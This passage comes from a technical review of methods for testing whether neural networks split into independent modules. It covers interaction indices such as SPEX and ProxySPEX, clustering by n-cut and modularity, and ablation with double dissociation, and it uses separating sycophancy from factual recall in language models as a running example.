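where Fᵢⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ. The result describes one input and one path. It can be zero because positive and negative stretches cancel, as they do for x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂² on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Like other methods based on second derivatives, it also misses the interactions in units that output max(0, x), so Janizek and colleagues replace the sharp bend with a smooth curve.

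The remaining methods only need the network's outputs. Let f(T) be the output when the parts in the set T keep their actual values and all other parts take baseline values. The interaction of i and j in the presence of T is the four-point difference

Δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T).

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2020, computes this difference twice, once with all the other parts absent and once with all of them present. Its detection score is the average of the squares of the two differences, apart from a scaling factor. It then merges the strongest pairs that share a member, much like finding connected components in an interaction graph. A score of zero means only that the pair doesn't interact in those two situations. For the function x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), the first two parts have a score of zero, although they interact whenever part 3 is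 present and part 4 is absent.

The Shapley interaction index averages over all sets of other parts. With d parts in total,

Iᵢⱼ = (1/(d − 1)) · Σₜ (mean of Δᵢⱼ(T) over all sets T of size t),

with t running from 0 to d − 2. The name comes from Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Since the index averages the differences without squaring them, opposite interactions can cancel. *IMPACT-VLA* applies a similar average to a robot controller, to find out how earlier and later parts of its input combine. As *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) explains, a positive value is consistent with inputs that complement each other, and a negative one with redundancy or suppression.

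The function x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃ shows how far these measures can disagree. Each xᵢ is 1 when part i is present and 0 when it is absent. Parts 1 and 2 reinforce each other when part 3 is absent and counteract each other when it is present.

| Measure | Treatment of part 3 | Score of parts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point difference | absent | 1 |
| Four-point difference | present | −1 |
| Shapley interaction index | average of both | 0 |
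| Integrated Hessians | rises gradually from 0 to 1 | 0.03 |
| Archipelago | average of both squares | 1 |

### How the measures are related

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, trace such disagreements to two choices. The first is what replaces an absent part: a fixed baseline, a random draw that ignores the parts still present, or a draw that depends on them. With the last option, correlated inputs can produce an interaction even in an additive function.

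The second choice is how to count interactions that involve parts beyond the pair being measured. A pure effect leaves them out, a full effect includes all of them, and a partial effect includes a share. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with a baseline of zero, the pure interaction of the first two variables is x₁x₂ and the full interaction is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The Shapley interaction index is partial and gives x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂x₃. Fumagalli and colleagues also class Integrated Hessians as partial. Among the measures used to find splits, Friedman's H-statistic is pure and the total interaction index is full. The total interaction index is the safest of these for modularity because it averages squared interactions over all settings of the other parts, so a zero means that the pair never interacts, at least on the distribution the researcher chose.

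Archipelago also scores how much a group of parts contributes to the output. This score is the output with only that group present, minus the output at the baseline. In the example, the first two variables score x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, so a high score can come entirely from their separate effects.

Pure and partial effects also differ in real models. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Although the word "but" lowered the score on its own, its partial effect was positive because it interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Computing these partial effects exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d words, whereas computing the pure or full interaction of one pair takes four.

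### SPEX

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid this exponential computation by assuming that few interactions matter. They treat the model's output as a function of a mask m, a list that records whether each part has been removed. For a film review, the parts are words, a marker for an unknown word replaces each removed word, and the output is the model's score for the review being positive. For generated text, the output measures how much probability the model still assigns to its original answer.

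Any function of a mask has a Fourier expansion with one coefficient F(T) for each set of parts T:

f(m) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of removed parts in T).

The double ablation of parts A and B, which measured the log-odds of agreeing with a mistaken user, gives a small example. The log-odds were 2.0 with neither part removed, −1.0 with A removed, 1.6 with B removed and −0.2 with both removed. The coefficients are 0.6 for the empty set, 1.2 for A, −0.1 for B and 0.3 for the pair, which is a quarter of the four-point difference of 1.2. The squares of the last three coefficients are 1.44, 0.01 and 0.09, and they add up to the variance of the four log-odds, 1.54.

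This is functional ANOVA for a model in which each part is removed independently with probability one half. Each squared coefficient divided by the variance is therefore a Sobol index, and the cross-split share of any proposed split can be computed from the indices of the sets that have parts on both sides.

With 100 parts there are about 10³⁰ coefficients. Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets. They can then find the large ones without checking every set:

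1. Draw eight random masks and form all 256 combinations of them, where combining two masks removes the parts that exactly one of them removes. Run the model on every combination.
2. Transform the 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds together the coefficients of a great many sets. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large one.
3. To identify the set behind a large sum, change all 256 masks in the same way, by toggling a fixed selection of parts, and run the model again. The large coefficient changes sign if the selection contains an odd number of the set's members. Each repetition therefore gives one yes-or-no clue about the set.
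4. Choose the selections from an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. The code's decoding algorithm can work out the set even if some clues are wrong.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far from every sum that contains them, which may expose others, and repeat.

Kang and colleagues do this with three independent batches of random masks. For 100 parts, each batch needs 41 versions of its 256 masks, for a total of 31,488 model calls. That is far fewer than the about 79 million possible sets of up to five parts, but it is still a lot of computation to explain one output. The code they use also limits the sets it can recover to roughly five members.

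To measure accuracy, they compared the fitted expansion with the model's actual output on 10,000 new random masks. The table gives R², the fraction of the output's variance that each approximation reproduces. The three tasks are judging film reviews, answering questions that require simple operations on a paragraph (DROP), and answering questions using several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The masked parts are words in the first two tasks and sentences in the third.

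| Task and number of parts | Single effects only | Single effects and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.48 | too slow | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | too slow | 0.63 |

These figures also indicate how additive the models are. On the longest film reviews, a sum of single-word effects explains 59% of the variance, so interactions account for at most 41%. SPEX explains another 12%, so interactions account for at least that much if the sum is close to the best possible one. The remaining 29% could come from interactions that SPEX missed or from errors in the coefficients it found.

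Kang and colleagues describe an interaction that single-word effects miss. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever") pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

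### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model calls roughly tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large joint coefficient, pairs of those words and the individual words should have large coefficients too. They tested this on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

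The method masks random subsets of parts, records the model's outputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to them, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. At each branch, it takes half the sum and half the difference of the coefficients on the two sides. For example, a tree that outputs 1 only when parts 1 and 2 are both present has four coefficients of ¼: the constant, one for each part and one for the pair. About 200 coefficients are usually enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

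For 100 parts, Butler and colleagues would use between about 1,300 and 5,300 masks. Over four datasets, ProxySPEX's approximation was 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, a linear regression that sets small effects to zero and includes no interactions. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX continued to improve after LASSO had stopped.

The trees perform worse when the hierarchy is missing, as in the earlier example x₁x₂x₃, where all the variance comes from the three-variable term. The first branch then brings no improvement whichever variable it uses, so the algorithm has no signal to guide it towards the right answer. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees did badly in simulations with ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

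### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They used 231 multiple-choice questions on American history from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups, each with 96 heads. For each group, they set 5,000 random subsets of heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. This took about two and a half hours on one processor.

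They then used the fitted expansion to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX consistently gave higher accuracy than both LASSO and the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. With 111 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy is about four percentage points, so the consistency is stronger evidence than any one comparison. Accounting for interactions evidently helps to predict which heads the model does not need.

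The expansion also divided the variation into the effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share due to interactions rose markedly in the deeper layers, and most of the rise came from interactions within a layer. Taken at face value, this makes it less likely that the heads within a single late layer split into independent modules.

The experiment's use of rescaling weakens that conclusion. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate, doubling it when half the heads were gone. This rescaling alone creates interactions within a layer. Suppose a layer has four heads, two of which contribute 1 each and two of which contribute nothing. The total is 2 with all heads present, 1 × 4/3 = 1.33 with either contributing head removed, and 0 with both removed. The four-point difference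 is −0.67, but without the rescaling it would be zero. The same rescaling applied at every depth, so it does not obviously explain the rise, but it may account for some of the interaction within layers.

The other problem is measuring accuracy, which can show an interaction even when the effects on the log-odds add. If the log-odds of the right answer are 1.5 and removing either of two heads lowers them by 1, the model fails only when both are removed, so the four-point difference in accuracy is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Averaging over 120 questions smooths this effect but does not eliminate it.

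More recent work on internal components mostly studies which components influence one another rather than whether their effects add. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes a method that produces a linear graph by fixing each attention head's choice of tokens and each neuron block's choice of stored values as they were when the model processed the prompt. Scores for the links in this graph predicted the effects of ablations in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, the effects of changing two components' contributions add by construction in a linear graph. An interaction that arises because one head changes where another attends would have to be measured in the original model.

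*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into small components and uses gradients to measure how strongly one component affects another on a given prompt. According to the paper, this measure reduces a nonlinear relationship to one number that holds only for that prompt. A more general measure would require a better description of the nonlinear relationships.

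### Why a list of strong interactions is not enough

Suppose a researcher uses ProxySPEX to test a proposed split of 96 heads into two groups of 48. The R² is 0.90, and none of the 200 largest coefficients involves heads from both groups. The groups may still not be independent, because weak interactions can add up, just as they can below the threshold of an interaction graph. The unexplained 10% of the variance could be spread over the 2,304 pairs of heads that cross the split, with each interaction too weak to be among the 200 largest.

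Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if interactions are not sparse, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that ProxySPEX can fail if interactions are not hierarchical. Treating an interaction's absence from the list as evidence of modularity therefore assumes that no diffuse or unusual interactions connect the two groups. Some interactions also occur on so few masks that the sample may include none of those masks.

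The variance that the list leaves unexplained is more informative. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) include it explicitly by decomposing a network's prediction into a constant, one function of each input and a single remainder for all interactions. To find the function for one input, they run the network with every other input held at its average and record the activations in the layer before the output. They then do the same with only that input held at its average. A regression isolates the part of the prediction that the first set of activations explains and the second cannot. This works because the network's last layer is linear.

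Caicedo and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to predict |x₁| + x₂³ + e^(x₃) + sin(2x₄), with a fifth input that had no effect. The recovered functions matched the true ones with an R² of 0.989, compared with 0.966 and 0.922 for two standard attribution methods. The sum of the recovered functions accounted for 97.5% of the variance in the network's output. The true function has no interactions, so the missing 2.5% must come either from interactions that the network learned by accident or from errors in the recovered functions. In preliminary experiments, they found the size of this remainder hard to interpret. Dividing it among pairs of inputs would require extra runs for each pair. They leave transformers to future work.

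A remainder of this kind can still serve as an upper limit on the cross-split share, because no sum of one-group functions can have an error smaller than that share. A researcher can take a fitted expansion, delete every term that crosses the split, and measure the error of what is left on new masks. If the error is 4% of the variance, the cross-split share is at most about 4%, allowing for sampling error. The limit holds even if the search missed interactions or its assumptions were wrong, because a poor fit only makes it looser.

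### Testing a named split of attention heads

The experiment on Llama comes closest of these to testing whether internal parts have additive effects, but it would need several changes to test the claim that sycophancy is separate from factual recall. As in the earlier version of that claim, the researcher would name the two sets of heads in advance, include a mistaken user in each question and measure log-odds instead of accuracy. Replacing activations with those from other prompts, instead of with zeros, would also remove the need for rescaling.

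The researcher could then estimate the cross-split share directly from sets of four runs. 400 sets would take 1,600 runs, each on a single question. Butler and colleagues needed 600,000 runs for each group of layers, because they evaluated 5,000 subsets on 120 questions each. The direct estimate needs fewer runs because it doesn't identify which heads interact.

If the split failed the test, the researcher could use the largest ProxySPEX coefficients that cross the split to identify the heads responsible. The researcher could then move one of those heads to the other group and test the new split on fresh questions.

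To predict what happens when a developer removes a whole group, the random masks would also need to change. Random masks leave about half of each group in place. If there are ten deference heads, only one mask in 1,024 removes them all, so a small cross-split share under random masks is very weak evidence about a model without any of them. Each mask should instead keep or remove each group as a whole.

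## Testing for clusters in weights and activations

The interaction tests measure how the output changes when a researcher changes two groups of parts. Clustering tests instead look within the network for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to other groups, or that behave alike. Some need only the weights, so a researcher can run them without choosing prompts or a behaviour to measure. However, the groups they find may not correspond to separate functions.

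### From a network to a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, represented image classifiers as graphs. In a fully connected network, each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them is nonzero. The edge's strength is the absolute value of that weight, so the graph does not show whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other.

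They score a division of the graph into k clusters by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of lines leaving cluster i) / (total strength of lines at the neurons in cluster i).

The denominator counts each line inside the cluster twice, once at each end. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, with weights of 0.9 from x₁ to y₁ and from x₂ to y₂, and 0.1 on the two crossing connections. If the clusters are {x₁, y₁} and {x₂, y₂}, the connections leaving each cluster have a total weight of 0.2, and the total connection weights of its two neurons add up to 2. A tenth of each cluster's connection strength therefore leads outside, and the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If all four weights were 0.5, half of each cluster's connection strength would lead outside.

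Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of line strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total line strength. Spectral clustering computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors tend to have similar values at strongly connected neurons, so the method uses each neuron's k values as its coordinates and groups nearby points with a standard algorithm. In the example, one eigenvector is constant and the other is 1 at x₁ and y₁ and −1 at x₂ and y₂, so the method correctly groups x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂.

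An alternative is the Q score, which Béna and Goodman used for their two groups of neurons. Q is the share of connection strength inside the groups minus the share expected if connections formed at random with each neuron's total connection strength unchanged. In the example, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Maximising Q also determines the number of groups, whereas spectral clustering requires choosing k in advance. The usual algorithms for maximising Q involve random choices, so their results vary between runs. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) describes running one of them, the Louvain algorithm, 100 times and grouping the units that most often end up together. This makes the groups more stable, but even a random graph can have a stable best division.

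### Comparison with shuffled networks

To test whether a network is more clusterable than chance, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of it with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer, then clustered each copy and computed its n-cut. A network whose weights were in no special arrangement would have a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies about 2% of the time.

They trained networks on small images of digits or clothes, then pruned them by removing 90% of the weights in stages while training continued. They also trained VGG, a larger convolutional network, on colour photographs. Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image, and the points of their graphs are channels instead of neurons. Some networks had dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, or a penalty on the absolute size (L1) or square (L2) of the weights. The table shows how many networks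 beat all 50 shuffles, before and after pruning.

| Training method | Fully connected (of 10) | Small convolutional (of 10) | VGG (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10, then 10 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Dropout | 10, then 10 | 2, then 0 | 0, then 5 |
| L1 penalty | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| L2 penalty | 1, then 6 | 10, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Whether a test finds clusters depends on the network's architecture and training method. The L2 counts for fully connected networks are less reliable than the others. Some of those networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained them until this no longer happened.

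A network can be more clustered than all its shuffled versions without having well-separated clusters. In the pruned digit networks with standard training, 74% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it on average, compared with 77% in the shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Five were more clustered than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and the sixth was more clustered than 99. For one of them, ResNet-50, the difference was dozens of standard deviations but only half a percentage point (34.4% against 34.9%). An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

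The result also depends on the number of clusters. Nearly all the pruned fully connected networks beat 320 shuffles when divided into 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none of 40 did when divided into two. A claim that sycophancy is separate from recall concerns a division into two, so evidence that a network divides well into twelve would not directly support it.

### Clusters without separate functions

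Two of Filan and colleagues' control experiments suggest that clusters can form for reasons unrelated to separate functions. In one, they trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. All ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten beat their shuffles after pruning. Yet memorising noise has no obvious subtasks to divide between modules. (When they used 60,000 such images, which the networks could not memorise, none beat its shuffles, so training alone does not produce the clusters.)

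In the other experiment, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training, then strengthened the starting weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After training and pruning, only 48% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 74% for ordinary starting weights. Accuracy on new digits was nearly identical, at 98.3% and 98.4%. The clusters came largely from the arbitrary starting weights rather than from the task.

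Other experiments tested the link between clusterability and function more directly, with mixed results. A network trained to recognise two side-by-side images and add their labels had a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions more consistently when the labels could differ than when they always matched. Filan and colleagues expected a network trained both to recognise digits and to count lines to be more clusterable than networks trained on either task alone, but its n-cut fell between theirs.

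Béna and Goodman approached the problem from the other side by fixing the structure and measuring the specialisation that followed. The network had to output one group's digit if both digits were odd or both even, and the other group's digit otherwise. As they varied the number of connections between the two groups, they measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing.** They trained a separate network to identify each digit from one group's activations.
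- **Ablation.** They trained a readout to identify both digits from both groups, then masked one group and measured the loss of accuracy on each digit.
- **Correlation.** They compared a group's activations on pairs of inputs that shared one digit but not necessarily the other.

They rescaled each measure so that 0 meant no relationship and 1 a perfect one, then subtracted a group's score on one digit from its score on the other. Suppose a probe of one group identifies its own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, and that guessing would be right 10% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.944 and 0.556, so the specialisation is about 0.39. If the other group has the same scores with the digits swapped, the whole network also scores 0.39.

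All three measures stayed low until the groups were almost disconnected. At Q = 0.4, each group of 25 neurons still sends about 69 connections to the other, plenty to convey which digit it received. In an earlier version with groups of 100 neurons (Béna and Goodman, 2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*), two of three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained.

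Specialisation depended on more than structure. Smaller groups specialised more, since a group with few neurons could not identify both digits. Groups specialised less when each saw both digits, and high correlation between the digits prevented specialisation. Specialisation also changed while the network ran. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, and when the images were noisy it kept falling at later steps. A measurement at a single step can therefore miss how much the groups share later.

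### Separate tasks that the weights do not show

A network can also keep two tasks separate without the sizes of its weights showing it. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained small networks on a function with four binary inputs and four binary outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. The networks learned the function perfectly.

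Patil and colleagues then measured the connection between each input and each output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products. If the weights reflected the task, the totals would be much smaller for pairs that crossed between the two halves. The totals for these pairs were significantly smaller at all three widths tested in networks with one hidden layer, but the tests did not detect the separation in the six networks with two or three hidden layers.

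These networks gave the right answers, so the influence along the crossing paths must have cancelled out or passed through inactive neurons, and neither can be detected from absolute weights. The tests were also weak, because each compared only four crossing totals with four others and could have missed a real difference.

Patil and colleagues pruned the networks by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining until accuracy fell below its original level, then used the last version that still matched it. The separation appeared in these sparse networks, where the crossing totals were significantly smaller. They later removed unnecessary neurons as well and added a method for finding modules. On a task of recognising two handwritten digits, this procedure found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. It was less successful when the subtasks shared inputs, and it rarely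 divided the middle layers correctly on a more complicated task with digits.

Pruning changes the network, however, so a split found after pruning may not exist in the original. It shows that separate modules can do the task, but a researcher still has to test for the split in the original network.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

Clustering by activity avoids the problem of cancelling weights, but it requires a definition of when two neurons are doing the same thing. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two kinds of definition. Upstream measures call neurons similar if their activations vary together across inputs, or if they respond to the same small changes in the input. Downstream measures call them similar if small changes in their activations affect the outputs in the same way, or if the second derivative of the loss with respect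 to both activations is large. (The loss is the error that training reduces.)

They applied eight versions of these measures to 249 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and clustered each layer by maximising Q. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families showed little agreement with each other. This disagreement already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

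In a language model, one neuron might respond to an insistent user and another to a flattering one, and both might make the model more likely to agree. A downstream measure would group these two neurons together, while an upstream measure might separate them. Conversely, two neurons could both respond to the name of a city, with one helping the model recall a fact about the city and the other making it repeat what the user said. The downstream grouping is more relevant to a developer who wants to remove sycophancy without affecting recall, because it is based on how the neurons affect the output.

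The downstream measure based on second derivatives comes closest to an interaction test. However, it averages the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. It also measures interactions in the loss instead of the output.

A high Q can also be misleading. Dropout raised Q more than any other training method Lange and colleagues tried, because groups of neurons became near-copies of one another. The researchers had expected dropout to spread functions over many neurons and lower Q. They point out that such groups have little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module. They also question whether Q's random baseline, designed for connections between points, is appropriate for similarities between neurons.

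### Training a network to have modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to have modules and then checked whether a clustering algorithm could find them. The networks controlled an agent that moved around a grid towards a goal. Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position and penalised long connections more than short ones. During training, they swapped neurons within a layer whenever this reduced the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the networks developed separate groups of neurons for moving the agent along different axes.

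The standard Louvain algorithm often split these groups, partly because each input neuron connects to many others. Soligo and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring clusters whenever this improved a combined score. The score is higher when most of the clusters' connection strength is internal and when the clusters match those computed from correlations between activations.

To check what the modules did, they replaced all of a module's parameters with −50, which effectively disabled it. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and disabling a different module in another network reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, disabling the two modules reduced moves along their axes by 91% and 42%. Some reduction is unsurprising if a module includes the output neurons for its own moves. The tasks with moving obstacles provide better evidence. In those tasks,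 the agent succeeded less often, but the proportion of its actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules evidently still worked.

When the modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in a task that involved reaching the right key. The experiment is a useful positive control because it shows that clustering can find functional modules when training has encouraged them, but it does not show whether ordinary training produces them.

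### Clusters in language models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules. Their algorithm groups neurons with texts on which they are highly active, and it favours modules of similar size. It scored better than five standard clustering algorithms, which shows that it optimises well. But it assigns every neuron to exactly one of a chosen number of modules, so it would return that many modules even for random activations. Comparing the model with shuffled activations would show whether the modules were more distinct than expected by chance.

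Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, accounted for chance co-occurrence when building their graph of neurons. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next word, and kept the top five in each layer. They linked two neurons if both were kept for the same prompt far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. After clustering this graph, they tested each group on new prompts by ablating it and, separately, by ablating almost all the other neurons in the same layers.

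One group consists of six neurons that help the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing them changed the model's predictions substantially. Of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers involved, keeping only these six and four that are among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts largely preserved the predictions. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, but removing several did damage the predictions, so the six neurons' effects are far from additive.

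These tests provide much better evidence of function than a graph score does, but they do not show that two groups work independently, which would require ablating both together. The groups also cover only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, and on 3.3% a group did so for at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed some groups, and that other computations may not depend on small sets of neurons.

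### What a positive or negative result means

If a network's weights cluster more strongly than shuffled copies of the same weights, the grouping is stronger than expected by chance, and a researcher can treat the groups as a candidate split. The researcher can then estimate the cross-split share and ablate each group, using prompts that weren't used for the clustering. Because the clusters are unlabeled, the researcher also has to find out which of them, if any, affects sycophancy or recall, and both could easily depend on the same cluster.

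A negative result is even harder to interpret, because the points of the graph may be the wrong units. In the earlier network, whose hidden units carry the sum and the difference of its two inputs, the two functions are completely separate. But every weight has an absolute value of 1 in the first layer and ½ in the second, so shuffling the weights leaves the graph unchanged, and the network has the same n-cut as all its shuffled versions. If the researcher rotates the hidden axes by 45 degrees, the crossing weights disappear and the n-cut for two clusters is zero.

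In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, two tasks were separable by subspaces but not by sets of neurons, which suggests that this also happens in trained networks. Finding no clusters among neurons therefore rules out only a split into groups of neurons, and only for the graph and number of clusters tested. To cluster directions instead, a researcher must first choose the directions, and that choice can change the n-cut without changing the network's outputs.

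## Ablation tests and double dissociation

Clustering can suggest which neurons belong together, but a researcher has to remove a group and see what changes to find out what it does. Removing one part is not enough to separate two functions. Suppose that a model without part B recalls many fewer facts but defers to users as often as before. Recall may be more fragile than deference, so that damage anywhere in the network would impair it first. This explanation becomes much less likely if removing another part reduces deference and spares recall. The two results together form a double dissociation, which is therefore stronger evidence of separate functions than a single dissociation.

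### The procedure

A basic test has four steps.

1. Choose two functions and a measure of each.
2. Choose two candidate parts, A and B, without using the prompts reserved for the test.
3. On the reserved prompts, measure both functions with the model intact, with A removed and with B removed.
4. Do the same with pairs of random parts that match A and B in size and layer.

The table gives invented results for the recurring example. Recall is the model's accuracy on questions where the user gives no opinion, and deference is how often it agrees with a user's wrong answer.

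| Part removed | Deference | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| A | 15% | 87% |
| B | 55% | 40% |
| Random part the size of A | 57% | 86% |
| Random part the size of B | 54% | 81% |

Saha and colleagues summarise such results in a double dissociation index. It is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. Here it is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If the candidate pair were no better than a random one, it would outscore all of 19 random pairs only 5% of the time. (A researcher who tries many candidate pairs needs a stricter threshold.)

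An ablated model that has lost a fact may appear to defer to the opinion in the prompt. To rule this out, the researcher should measure deference only on questions that the ablated model still answers correctly without the opinion, and compare it with the intact model's deference on the same questions.

### Replacement values and compensation

The result of an ablation also depends on what value replaces the part's activation. Suppose a part's activation is 6 when the user gives an opinion and 4 otherwise, and half the prompts contain an opinion. A later neuron computes max(0, 3 − x), where x is the part's activation, so it is inactive in normal use. Setting the part to zero gives this neuron an activation of 3, and any damage this activation causes is unrelated to the user's opinion. Setting the part to its average, 5, also removes the information about the opinion but keeps the later neuron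 inactive.

If the researcher resamples the activation from a random prompt, half the draws leave it unchanged, so the average effect is half what it would be if every draw changed it. Taking the replacement from the same question without the opinion, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem. Most of the experiments described below delete weights or set activations to zero, so some of the damage to the supposedly spared function may come from giving later layers values they never received in training.

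Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation by compensating for it. Suppose an early attention head adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, and a later head adds 1.5 only when the early head's contribution is missing. Removing the early head lowers the log-odds by 0.5, removing the later one changes nothing, and removing both lowers them by 2. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Something similar may explain why removing any one of the six neurons that help Llama follow "an" with a vowel did almost no damage.

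Removing the early head while holding the later head at its original activation measures the early head's full direct effect, which is 2. But the drop of 0.5 is the right figure for predicting what happens when a developer deletes the early head.

### Learned weight masks

So far the researcher has had to propose the parts. Csordás and colleagues instead search for the weights that a function needs. They freeze a trained network and give each weight i a number lᵢ, which determines the probability of keeping that weight. This probability starts at 0.9. They then repeatedly sample masks that switch weights on or off, and adjust the numbers to minimise

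error on the chosen task + α · Σ lᵢ.

The second term, scaled by α, favours removing weights that the task does not need. At the end, they keep every weight whose probability is above one half. They then invert the mask, removing only the weights it had kept, to test whether the rest of the network still works without them.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Guessing would be right 1% of the time. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum left accuracy on the first at 99% and reduced accuracy on the second to 2%. A feedforward network showed the same pattern, but less cleanly. Accuracy was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second after the first removal, and 92% on the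 first and 21% on the second after the other.

The recurrent network's double dissociation is almost perfect, yet both parts do addition. The network had learned it twice, once for each set of inputs and outputs. A similar result could mislead a researcher studying sycophancy. If the recall questions were about geography and the deference questions about arithmetic, the ablations might separate geography from arithmetic rather than recall from deference. Using the same questions for both measures avoids this.

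Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights used for only one class in networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They trained one mask on all the photographs and ten others with a different class left out of each, so that weights needed only for the missing class would drop out. Accuracy fell sharply on that class and only slightly on the others. Networks that had lost the weights for airplanes often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Inverting a mask is less informative when two functions share weights, because it also removes the shared weights and damages both functions.

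Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied learned masks to two steps of a single task. A network had to pick the odd one out of four images. In three, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They searched the trained network for one subnetwork that detected whether a shape was inside another and one that detected contact. They then tested each subnetwork, and the network without it, on image sets in which the odd one out broke only one of the conditions. Other tasks involved the number of shapes or, for the small language model BERT-Small, whether two words in a sentence were singular or plural.

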